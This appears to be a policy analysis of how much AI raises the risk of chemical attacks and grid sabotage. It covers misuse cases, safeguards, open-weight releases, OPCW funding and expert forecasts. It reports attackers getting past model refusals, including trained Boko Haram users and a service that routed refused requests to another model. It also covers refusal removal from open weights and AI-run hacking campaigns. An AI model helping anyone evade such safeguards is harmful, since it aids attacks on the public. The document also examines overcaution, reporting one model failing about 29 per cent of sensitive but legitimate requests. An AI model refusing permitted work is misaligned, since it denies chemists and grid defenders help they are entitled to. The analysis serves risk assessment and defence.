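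The Islamic State's own advice on AI has been amateurish. In June 2025 a magazine published by its branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan declared AI a personal religious duty, then retracted the claim. The magazine also suggested asking chatbots for religiously acceptable business ideas, such as modest fashion. But published propaganda is a poor guide to what such groups do in private.

Lone attackers may want revenge, fame or a part in a larger cause. The threat of retaliation does little to deter people who have no territory or organisation to protect and may not expect to survive. Their main obstacles are a lack of skill, money and partners, and often their own hesitation. A chatbot can instruct them and may also weaken that hesitation. CSIS worries that extremist chatbots could act as mentors, validating grievances and encouraging commitment, although it stresses that most isolated people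 never become terrorists.

Some people who look like lone attackers also get help from others. Researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, told DW that extremists share AI prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. After a bombing in Delhi in November 2025, Indian investigators reportedly alleged in a charge sheet that the main suspect had used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket. He also had links to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch. The charge sheet is an accusation, and it doesn't rule out that he could have learned the same things from YouTube alone.

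A lone attacker could much more plausibly carry out a small chemical attack than cause a regional blackout. Someone who managed to obtain a toxic chemical and survived handling it could release it in a single building. Even with a very capable AI agent, one person would struggle to attack hundreds of power facilities, for the reasons GovAI gives.

### What documented misuse shows

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign, probably backed by a state, in which AI carried out attacks autonomously. In September 2026 it reported that every class of attacker it had investigated since then had adopted this method. Anyone can now download software that reproduces much of the method. But people still choose the targets and review the results, and several of the most serious breaches in the 2026 report came from operations where a person directed every step.

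The campaign is good evidence that AI can do much of the work of breaking into networks, but weaker evidence about sabotage. A spy wants the victim's systems to keep running and can take whatever information is there, while a saboteur has to produce a particular physical result, such as a blackout. However, a state might use espionage to prepare for sabotage, so a break-in that looks like spying isn't necessarily harmless.

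The September report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, which include cyber operations, biology and conventional weapons but not chemical weapons. The best evidence about a terrorist organisation comes from a University of Cambridge study published in July 2026. Its author, Antonia Juelich, did 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*.

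The following cases show how far apart an attempt, a blocked request, real assistance and completed harm can be.

| Who and what they attempted | Blocked requests | Help from AI | Completed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One French-speaking political hacker, who targeted 42 organisations | not given | Wrote attack tools and ran agents | Broke into at least 14 and published personal data |
| A group in Yemen developing guided rockets and missiles | Many, but not all | Wrote guidance software | None known; a test launch apparently failed |
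| Researchers planning risky work on a virus | All of the first requests | Later edited research documents | None known |
| Two researchers studying or redesigning toxins | Few, by design | Helped with the research | None known |
| Boko Haram, planning attacks and improving weapons | Some, but trained users got past them | Gave advice on explosives and tactics | Attacks took place, but nobody has measured what AI added |

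The hacker's case is the clearest example of AI substantially helping someone cause harm, but the harm was a mass invasion of privacy, with no physical damage. The results are less certain in cases closer to physical weapons.

Press coverage made the safeguards sound more effective than they were. The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* fits only some of the five biology cases in Anthropic's report. Anthropic banned the accounts, but several of the researchers had already received help. One used Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. Another customer had a much stronger model draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The toxin work went largely unhindered because Anthropic had designed the relevant filter to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds.

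"Weapons" is also too strong a word for most of this work. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and the same research could lead to medicines or vaccines. Many of the scientists appeared to work for state-supported programmes, and Anthropic was suspicious partly because they hid their locations or described their work vaguely. But a researcher in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has a reason to hide their location even if the research is innocent.

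The toxin cases are the closest to the chemical scenario, because a toxin harms only the people exposed to it. They involved trained researchers, which fits the Vienna experts' view of AI as an accelerator. The rocket case also fits this view, because the group in Yemen already had hardware and expertise, and used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers. When its test apparently failed, within hours the group asked Claude why. Such faster trial and error could have helped Aum Shinrikyo, though there is no evidence that it led to a working weapon in the Yemen case.

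The Boko Haram study is more worrying in one respect, because it concerns people who were already killing others. Both major factions set up special units to question chatbots and pass the answers to commanders. Islamic State-linked trainers visited one faction between 2023 and 2025, and one session reportedly drew 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. Former members said AI had helped the factions make more powerful explosives and carry out attacks that used fewer fighters more effectively.

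These are recollections, and a group that has fought for years might have learned to use smaller units without AI. Juelich does not claim that any attack would have been impossible without AI, or measure how much AI helped. Some former members were open to the idea of mass-casualty weapons, but the factions used AI for conventional weapons. The study therefore gives much more direct support for taking ordinary attacks seriously than for the chemical scenario.

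Anthropic's report has other limits. The company chose the cases because they were notable, so they don't show what misuse usually looks like. It sees only what happens on its own platform, and it has no comparison with what the same people would have achieved without AI. It also has a commercial interest in how the public sees its safeguards. ABC7 Chicago's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) notes that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. However, the report includes embarrassing details that a pure advertisement would probably have left out, such as that Claude wrote much of the code for a service that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse.

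### What the lack of a known catastrophe shows

Nobody has publicly established that AI enabled a regional blackout or a mass-casualty chemical attack. Sceptics can reasonably treat this as evidence that such attacks are still very hard. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on how many people have tried to carry one out.

If each of *n* independent attempts has a chance *s* of success, the chance that all of them fail is:

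P = (1 − s)ⁿ

If terrorists had made 100 serious attempts at a mass-casualty chemical attack with AI's help and all had failed, that would be quite reassuring. A chance of success above about 3 per cent per attempt would have made at least one success over 95 per cent likely. After only three failures, by the same standard, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 63 per cent.

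The public record contains very few clear attempts to use AI for power grid sabotage or chemical attacks. Attempts at ordinary cyber misuse are common, and Anthropic banned 832 accounts for it between March 2025 and March 2026. But asking a model to help steal passwords is not an attempt to cause a blackout, nor is asking one alarming question about a nerve agent an attempted chemical attack. Counting such requests as failed attacks would greatly inflate the number of attempts and make the record look much more reassuring than it should.

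Some attempts are also hidden. Trainers were teaching Boko Haram commanders to use AI as early as 2023, but the study that revealed the extent of this training appeared in July 2026. The public learned of the attack on the British power plant from a newspaper, only about a month after it happened. The plant was far too small for its operator to be legally required to report the attack. A person who tries and fails to make a toxic chemical may leave no trace except some ruined materials, and the police may keep a foiled plot secret.

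Even a complete list of attacks by states would reveal little about what states are able to do. A government that has prepared to black out a rival's grid but holds back for fear of retaliation would be absent from the list, as would one that can't do it. If fear of retaliation is why a government hasn't attacked, a war could quickly change its decision, even without any improvement in AI.

The formula also assumes that *s* stays the same, but newer models may raise it. An attacker's failure with a 2024 chatbot is only weak evidence of what the same person could do with a late-2026 model. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse cases in Anthropic's September report involved its most capable models, so they don't show how much those models would help an attacker.

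The lack of a catastrophe still counts against some of the stronger claims about AI. Nobody could hide a blackout that affected 100 million people, although AI's part in it might stay hidden. If AI had already given 1,000 willing people a year a 1 per cent chance each of causing a catastrophe, ten would succeed in an average year, and the chance of a year without any successes would be about 0.004 per cent. The record is therefore more reassuring about lone attackers, who are numerous and have little to fear from retaliation, than about the few states that may already be able to black out a large region.

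## How far safeguards, open models and physical defences change the risk

Someone trying to use AI to make a chemical weapon or cause a blackout has to get useful help from a model, then overcome obstacles that have nothing to do with AI. Developers control the first step only for models that stay on their own computers. Governments, chemical suppliers and power companies control much of the rest.

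### Refusals, filters, monitoring and vetted access

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the American company's first open-weight model, describes one method. A model given the company's safety policy wrote several answers to each request. Another model removed the answers that helped with something harmful or refused something harmless. A version of Beam then trained on the remaining answers without seeing the policy, so it had to learn the policy's underlying principles. In a second stage, it was rewarded for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

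Filters are separate programs that check a request before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. They can catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. Account monitoring tracks a user's requests over a longer period, because a series of questions may look suspicious even if each one looks innocent. The developer can then ban the user or contact the police.

With vetted access, a developer withholds a model's most sensitive abilities from the public and offers them to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could prepare their defences, according to *A Safe Path to Open Weights* by Thinking Machines, another American developer. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists limits on access and changes to the model itself among the measures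 common to 12 companies' safety policies.

Several layers of safeguards should work better than one. If refusals, filters and monitoring each missed 10 per cent of harmful requests, and their failures were independent, one harmful request in 1,000 would get past all three. But the failures are probably not independent, because a harmful request that looks legitimate may get past both the model's refusals and a filter. Testers still get past the safeguards on leading models at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

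Imperfect safeguards can still be useful. A novice who needs help for months has to get past them many times, and each attempt gives the developer another chance to notice. Safeguards are less useful against a trained chemist, who may need only a few answers that look much like ordinary work, or a state, which can do without a foreign company's chatbot.

### What blocking too much costs chemists and defenders

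Stricter safeguards also block more legitimate work. Reflection tested Beam on conversations in 15 categories of harm, from fraud to chemical weapons.

| Type of request | Desired response | How often Beam gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | Answer | 87.7% |
| Sensitive but legitimate | Answer | 70.8% |
| Harmful, but with an unclear or innocent-looking purpose | Refuse or redirect | 83.4% |
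| Clearly harmful | Refuse or redirect | 94.7% |

Beam therefore failed to help with about 29 per cent of sensitive but legitimate requests. These rates cover all 15 categories, so the rate for chemists could differ. Beam refused or redirected only 3.4 per cent of 100,000 ordinary prompts. Refusals and redirections mostly affect people whose work resembles an attacker's, such as toxicologists, pesticide researchers and the engineers who protect power companies.

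Attackers are rare, so most of the people a safeguard blocks may be innocent. Suppose a model receives 100,000 legitimate but sensitive questions about toxic chemicals and 100 harmful ones. Beam refused or redirected 86.2 per cent of harmful requests about chemical weapons. At its rates for both kinds of request, it would stop about 86 harmful ones and fail to help with about 29,000 legitimate ones. This could be worthwhile if one of the 86 would have led to deaths and most of the chemists lost only a few minutes. It would be less worthwhile if the attackers could get the same answers elsewhere.

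Delays may be more harmful in cybersecurity, where a defender may be trying to fix a flaw before an attacker uses it. Vetted access helps, but a small utility without a security department may struggle to apply for it or use it well.

The trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones may become less severe as models improve. Reflection used the same safety training on a model five times as large and, in an early version of its test, found about half as many unnecessary refusals. But the larger model also did about 3 per cent worse on harmful requests, so some trade-off remained.

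### Why open-weight models matter

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private. Developers of open-weight models publish theirs. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes publishing weights as a one-way decision. A company that keeps its weights private can still publish them later, but it can't take them back once they are public.

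| Safeguard | Closed model | Open-weight model on a private computer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The developer can keep improving it | The user can remove it |
| Filters | The developer can check every request and answer | The user decides whether to have any |
| Account monitoring | The developer can investigate and ban users | The developer sees nothing |
| Vetted access | The developer can give different users different abilities | Anyone who downloads the weights has them all |

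Websites can stop offering a dangerous model, which deters casual users, but other people may already have copies. Running the largest models also takes expensive computers and technical skill. Tse and colleagues therefore think the risk from the most capable open models is concentrated among well-resourced attackers. This makes open models a more serious problem in the hands of criminal groups and states than in those of a lone novice. Renting access to an open model from a hosting company is much easier, but the company could run filters and ban users.

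The loss of control also has benefits. A power company can run an open model on its own network without sending sensitive data to anyone, and the provider can't change or withdraw the model. A chemist has reason to use an open model if a closed model keeps refusing legitimate questions.

In July 2026 AISI estimated that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks, and one from almost seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell outside the four-to-seven-month range on AISI's main simulated attack, where it did worse than a model released seven months before it.

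AISI also said its results don't predict whether open models will soon match the sudden jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. A later open model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

AISI warned that its estimate of the gap between open and closed models applies only to cyber skills. Some evidence suggests that the gap varies by field. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI found its open model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below one of its best closed models on a test of practical biology knowledge. AISI was still measuring a gap of at least six months in cybersecurity that year. A small difference in scores doesn't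 necessarily mean a short delay, and neither result shows how far open models trail in chemistry.

Attackers might also get access to closed models if someone stole the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but warned that the data centres holding the weights may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A state that stole a leading model wouldn't have to wait for open models to match it.

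Developers may be able to build a safeguard into a model's weights by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. This can resist later tampering about ten times as well as defences added after training, according to the same report, but may make the model less useful. Thinking Machines thinks filtering could work in biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge comes from particular documents. It may be less effective in chemistry if a model can infer the missing knowledge from general principles. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that nobody yet knows how effective safeguards for open models will be.

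### How Reflection judged Beam

Reflection judged Beam safe to release because it considered the model's marginal risk small. The company compared Beam with 12 other open models and rated its effect "Limited" for chemical weapons, biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. "Limited" means Beam does not materially help attackers more than defenders, or add materially to the threats that comparable open models already pose.

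For chemical weapons, the main comparison of knowledge was WMDP-Chemistry, a multiple-choice test of 408 questions. Beam answered 62.4 per cent correctly, and the models' scores ranged from 58.6 to 78.2 per cent. A simple correction for guessing lowers the score to about 50 per cent for Beam and about 71 per cent for GLM-5.3, the best model. Anyone who wanted this kind of knowledge could already get more of it from GLM-5.3 than from Beam.

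This is reasonable evidence that Beam added little chemical knowledge, though Reflection acknowledges that the test doesn't measure practical help. The company also tested how readily Beam gives harmful chemical advice, but those results are less informative for an open model, because users can remove the refusals and run a version that Reflection didn't test.

Reflection's only trial with people was in biology. Reflection asked 20 novices to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero and one Kimi user earned most of that group's points. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices. The scores fit that conclusion, but the trial was too small to establish it. It also had no group without AI, so it couldn't measure how much either model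 helped.

Irregular, an outside evaluator, found that Beam succeeded at 43 to 60 per cent of individual cyber tasks, depending on the category, but did not finish any of the longer simulated attacks. Irregular judged that Beam did not materially change the threat.

Thinking Machines justified releasing its Inkling models with a similar argument, but it also made versions that did not refuse harmful requests. It found that these versions gave no new uplift on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber tasks and were comparable to existing open models. Tests like these are more useful for an open release because they estimate what an attacker could get from the model after removing its refusals.

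The argument for judging models this way is strong when the comparison is accurate, because blocking one release prevents little harm if equally dangerous models are already available. If Reflection had kept Beam private, an attacker could have downloaded GLM-5.3 instead, while researchers and companies would have lost a useful model.

### How the baseline rises

Each new open model becomes part of the baseline for the next one. OpenAI's August 2025 assessment of gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared the model with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. By November 2026, Reflection was comparing Beam with models including gpt-oss and the larger Inkling model, which Thinking Machines had released because it added no material risk beyond that of earlier open models.

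If each release raises the risk by a fraction *g* over the one before, the risk after *n* releases is:

Rₙ = R₀ × (1 + g)ⁿ

If each model release increased the risk by 5 per cent, 15 releases would roughly double it, yet every developer could truthfully say that its own model had made little difference. At one release a month, the doubling would take 15 months, about the time between gpt-oss and Beam. The 5 per cent figure is invented, and many releases may add no risk because they are weaker than models already available.

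Beam's own results include a small step of this kind. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam came first with 61 per cent, ahead of GLM-5.2 with 60.7 per cent, a difference far too small to matter. Every model in the comparison scored at least 48 per cent, while the reference score for human experts was 31 per cent. A model could therefore be "no worse than existing models" on this test and still answer the questions much better than a typical expert.

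*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this problem to a frog in slowly heating water, because the total danger could grow without anyone noticing. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to comparing a new model with every model already available, because some of those are unsafe. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that companies could each behave recklessly because they expect their competitors to do the same.

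A fixed baseline would show the total increase in risk. OpenAI's threshold for chemical and biological weapons uses the tools of 2021, so it doesn't become easier to meet as rival models improve. But a fixed baseline could lead a developer to withhold a model that adds nothing to what attackers already have. It would be better to also use a marginal baseline, which measures what a model adds to existing tools. Governments could use the fixed baseline to judge how much danger has built up and how much to spend on other defences, and developers could use the marginal one to decide whether withholding a particular model would achieve anything.

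Developers could also be more cautious about releasing model weights. Tse and colleagues argue that open models need more cautious limits than closed ones because no later safeguard can make up for a mistake. Their framework comes from the research group Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, so a leading open developer accepts this argument. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing models in tiers according to demonstrated safety rather than precedent. Thinking Machines suggests starting with a limited group, then offering monitored public access, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. Delaying release would give defenders more time, but it would do little to protect the grid if another developer published an equally capable model first.

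### Chemical controls and the OPCW's missing money

Even with an AI model's help, an attacker needs materials to make a working chemical weapon, and existing controls apply whichever model the attacker uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its 193 members to outlaw chemical weapons in their own countries and to declare certain chemicals and facilities. Inspectors can visit the declared facilities. National authorities also restrict exports, and suppliers can refuse or report suspicious customers.

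If controls on chemicals cut a novice's chance of obtaining the materials from 30 to 10 per cent, the chance of completing the whole plan also falls by two-thirds, even if a model gives perfect answers about everything else. However, the experts in the Vienna survey thought models could help people deceive suppliers, so a failure of model safeguards could also weaken these controls. Many toxic chemicals have ordinary industrial uses, so governments can't simply ban them.

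The treaty has much less effect on a government that is willing to break it. In October 2025 the head of the OPCW called the growing number of alleged chemical attacks "of great concern" (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*). Inspectors and the new Syrian authorities have found large quantities of lethal weapons that the Assad government never declared. Anyone who stole finished weapons could skip research and production, so destroying these stocks removes a danger that chatbot safeguards don't address.

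That work is now short of money. The OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told member countries in November 2026 that the agency was missing a quarter of its annual budget of about $91 million, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. By October the United States had paid only 20 per cent of its €17 million contribution for the year. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* puts the total shortfall at about €20 million, so the unpaid American share would be roughly two-thirds of it.

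The OPCW has used up its €8 million reserve. Dallafior said it would pause operational activities in December to revise its plans for 2027, which could affect its work in Syria. Germany and Spain together gave €1.75 million in November, but earmarked it for purposes outside the general budget, according to Sada El-Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027*. Dallafior warned that activities might be suspended from January.

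A pause would not end the treaty or the national laws that support it, and suppliers could keep checking their customers. The pause would probably first affect inspections, investigations and the destruction of old weapons, which matter more for states than for lone attackers. A long pause could do more damage if experienced staff left. In 2022 member countries relaxed a rule limiting staff to seven years so that the OPCW could keep or rehire people with the skills it needed, according to C&EN's *Chemical weapons agency gets budget for year ahead* (2022). A shortage of money would also make it harder for the OPCW to adopt the AI tools its own working group recommended.

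If prevention fails, emergency services can reduce deaths by identifying the chemical, moving people away and treating them quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists measures against chemical and biological attacks together, but several of its examples, such as contact tracing and screening DNA orders, work only against biological ones. Stockpiles of suitable medicines and equipment would help after a chemical attack.

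### Grids that can break apart and recover

Power companies can divide their networks into separate zones, require more than a password to log in, and fix known flaws. These measures help even if an AI model doesn't refuse an attacker's request, but they could weaken as models get better at breaking into networks. Equipment that staff can operate by hand and backups kept offline are harder for an attacker to reach from a computer.

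Decentralisation limits how much of the grid one successful attack can affect. A grid with many small power stations loses little when one stops, and a region that can disconnect and run on its own may avoid a blackout that starts elsewhere. The Polish grid could have coped with losing every wind and solar farm that hackers attacked in 2025, but many of the farms used the same equipment, which made them easier to attack together. A thousand small generators with the same control software could be less secure than 50 large ones with different systems, so decentralisation works best when the equipment and the companies that control it also vary.

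Disconnecting a region also has a drawback, because its neighbours can no longer supply it with power when a power station breaks down. Operators therefore benefit most from regions that are normally connected but can separate safely in an emergency.

Recovery planning may be the most useful defence against a catastrophe. In GovAI's main scenario, restoring power after three days instead of seven would reduce the cost from $100 billion to about $43 billion, if every day cost the same. To recover faster, companies need generators that can start without power from the grid, spare parts for equipment that takes a long time to replace, and staff who have practised operating the system by hand.

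They also have to plan for failures outside the grid. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because staff couldn't get to work. Repair crews could have the same problem after a long blackout if they had no fuel or working phones.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence of how well most such protective measures work against AI-related threats. The case for better grid recovery is stronger than that suggests, because the same spare parts and trained crews are useful whether a blackout is caused by hackers or by storms, which have cut off far more American customers. Power companies pay for these preparations, but much of the benefit goes to their customers and other businesses, so they may spend too little unless regulators require more or help with the cost.

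## How to judge when the risk has become credible

How much to spend on filters, inspectors or trained repair crews depends on how much harm to expect from attacks. Test scores, criminal cases and surveys each bear on only part of that question. A simple formula shows how they fit together:

Expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it succeeds

In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) apply this formula to catastrophic terrorism. They judge that AI-assisted planning will probably raise both the number of attempts and the chance of success, partly because a lone attacker can get guidance without the risk of involving another person. They are less sure that it will make successful attacks more harmful, since physical obstacles remain. They warn that these judgements cover only the direction of each change, not its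 size. A rise in the chance of success from 1 to 1.1 per cent would be as consistent with them as a rise to 50 per cent.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose small groups with some chemistry training make two serious attempts at a chemical attack each year. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI, low | With AI, central | With AI, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
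| Attempts per year | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Deaths per successful attack | 40 | 40 | 60 | 120 |
| Expected deaths per year | 4 | 4 | 18 | 144 |

In the central case, AI increases the number of attempts by 50% because some groups that had thought the project hopeless decide to try. It doubles the chance of success by helping people correct their mistakes, and it makes each successful attack 50% deadlier by improving planning. Together, these changes make expected deaths 4.5 times as high, though none is dramatic on its own.

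Uncertainty multiplies in the same way. The low and high cases differ by a factor of three for attempts, four for the success rate and three for deaths per successful attack, so they differ by a factor of 36 for expected deaths. Someone who underestimates AI models will probably underestimate their effect on all three factors. If each factor has a one-in-ten chance of reaching its high value, the chance that all three do may therefore be much higher than the one in 1,000 it would be if they were independent.

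It would also take years to find out which column was right. Without AI, an attack would succeed about once a decade, and the chance of a year without a successful attack would be about 90 per cent. In the central case that chance would be 73 per cent, so one such year would hardly distinguish the two. Anyone who wants an answer sooner has to estimate the factors separately, from other evidence.

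### What expert opinion is worth

Past attacks are too few to supply most of these numbers, so analysts ask experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early models of AI risk must rely heavily on expert elicitation, a structured method of collecting specialists' judgements. It notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses this method to estimate the risks of power plants. Estimates of AI risk are harder to check, however. Nuclear engineers can compare parts of their estimates with how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has a similar record for AI-assisted chemical attacks.

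Expert estimates of the risk can depend on which experts agree to take part. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the non-profit SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. People who think AI is dangerous, or who believe in quantifying risk, may be more willing to spend weeks on such a study.

Few people are experts in both AI and chemistry, or in both AI and power grids. AI specialists may know how fast models improve but not why laboratory work fails or how grid operators respond to a fault. Chemists and grid engineers may understand the physical steps but judge AI by a chatbot they tried a year ago. Members of a panel drawn from only one of these groups will tend to have the same gaps in their knowledge, so their agreement will be weaker evidence than it seems.

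Vague wording hides other disagreements. Kempkey and colleagues use a British intelligence scale on which "likely" means roughly 55 to 75 per cent and "a realistic possibility" means 40 to 50 per cent. Without the scale, many readers would probably take "a realistic possibility" to mean something much less likely. Broad categories cause a similar problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* groups AI-enabled cyberweapons and the misuse of AI for chemical and biological threats under one heading, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities". An expert who rates that category as severe might be thinking of either ransomware or nerve agents.

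### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The most developed forecasts of AI misuse concern biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59 per cent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

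The participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI had reached certain abilities or that governments and companies had adopted certain safeguards.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems | 1.5% |
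| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with strong safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row include protection against attempts to trick models, and a legal duty for companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The institute says they also require the leading models to stay closed, meaning that their weights are not released.

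The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. The median estimate is slightly lower for a model that let half of all non-experts make a live virus than for one that did well on a test, though the first model would be far more alarming. The difference is small, and medians from separate questions don't have to be consistent. But the answers suggest that many participants reacted more to the general idea of a more dangerous AI than to the specific ability it had.

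The forecasts also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study, reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute then tested this with SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched them by April 2025.

Taken literally, that should have moved the estimate for 2028 from 0.3 towards 1.5 per cent. But when the institute surveyed 77 forecasters later in 2025, the median was again 0.3 per cent, according to Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The second survey had a different mix of people and also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, people may take a test less seriously once a model has passed it. If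 so, they are poor at predicting how a result will change their estimates.

The second survey also asked participants to predict the result of the laboratory trial with 153 novices. The groups differed a lot.

| Group | Predicted success with the internet only | Predicted success with AI and the internet |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

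The 30 biosecurity experts ranked between these two groups in accuracy. The virologists knew the most about the work, but their forecasts were the furthest from the result, perhaps because skilled people forget how hard a task is for a beginner. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small and that one trial can't settle whether forecasters predict better than specialists.

After the forecasters learned the result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, which is a sensible response to one trial with older models. But the forecasters already disagreed widely before the trial. In the original survey, a quarter put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times as high.

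Experts therefore underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. Raising every expert forecast because AI keeps surprising people would correct the first mistake but make the second one worse.

### No equivalent for chemical weapons or the grid

No published forecast of this kind seems to exist for AI-assisted chemical attacks or regional blackouts, probably partly because of the attention given to biology. A commentary in TIME argues that AI companies and policymakers focus too heavily on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and give much less attention to other scenarios.

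The size of the possible harm is another reason. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by GovAI, considers a future in which AI lets an extra 10 per cent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering make viruses as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan attacks. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent. That would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion in harm. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the estimate reached similar medians, though with high uncertainty. Even a 10 per cent yearly chance of GovAI's $100 billion blackout would have an expected cost of only $10 billion a year.

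These figures don't apply directly to chemical weapons. A chemical attack that kills 100,000 people is much harder to imagine than an epidemic that does, but one that kills or seriously injures 50 is much easier. Specialists who graded written chemical attack plans for Amazon gave the AI-assisted plans an average 11 per cent chance of causing mass casualties, but a yearly forecast would also need an estimate of how many people would try.

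A useful chemical weapons forecast would set a lower threshold for harm and estimate the risk from novices separately from the risk from people with some training. A power grid forecast would have to separate states from other attackers, because the main uncertainty about a strong state is whether it will attack.

### Dark speculation

Forecasters can only put a probability on an event that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined yet. It warns against the "Lucretius problem", the habit of judging future risks only from past experience. An analyst with this habit would conclude from the short blackouts in Ukraine that every blackout caused by a cyberattack will be short.

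The method has three steps. One team writes detailed stories of catastrophes, including what caused each one and what might have limited it. Insurance underwriters, whose job is to put a price on risk, then estimate how likely each story is and how much it would cost. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process starts again with new stories. The two groups work independently so that the people who invent a story don't also decide how probable it is.

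The underlying mathematics extends the basic formula to a whole set of events. In its simplest form, the total loss over a period *t* is:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

*N* is the number of catastrophes in that period, which varies by chance, and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. If the size of a loss doesn't depend on how many catastrophes occur, the expected total is the average number multiplied by the average loss. Decision-makers can also use this model to see how likely a very bad decade is, which they couldn't do with a single estimate.

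The method has a partial precedent in American terrorism insurance. Each year, the government gives insurers an invented attack and asks what it would cost them. The 2024 scenario was a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that the Federal Insurance Office, which runs the exercise, could choose an attack that involves AI. Getting estimates for a chemical attack or a long blackout this way would take little extra work, because insurers already do the exercise. The Lloyd's blackout study of 2015 did something similar for the grid.

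The Atlanta exercise asked insurers only to estimate losses. Insurers know what buildings and lost business cost, but they have no special knowledge of how often an attack method that terrorists have never used will succeed. Such exercises therefore work best for estimating harm and worst for estimating the number of attempts and the chance of success, where AI matters most.

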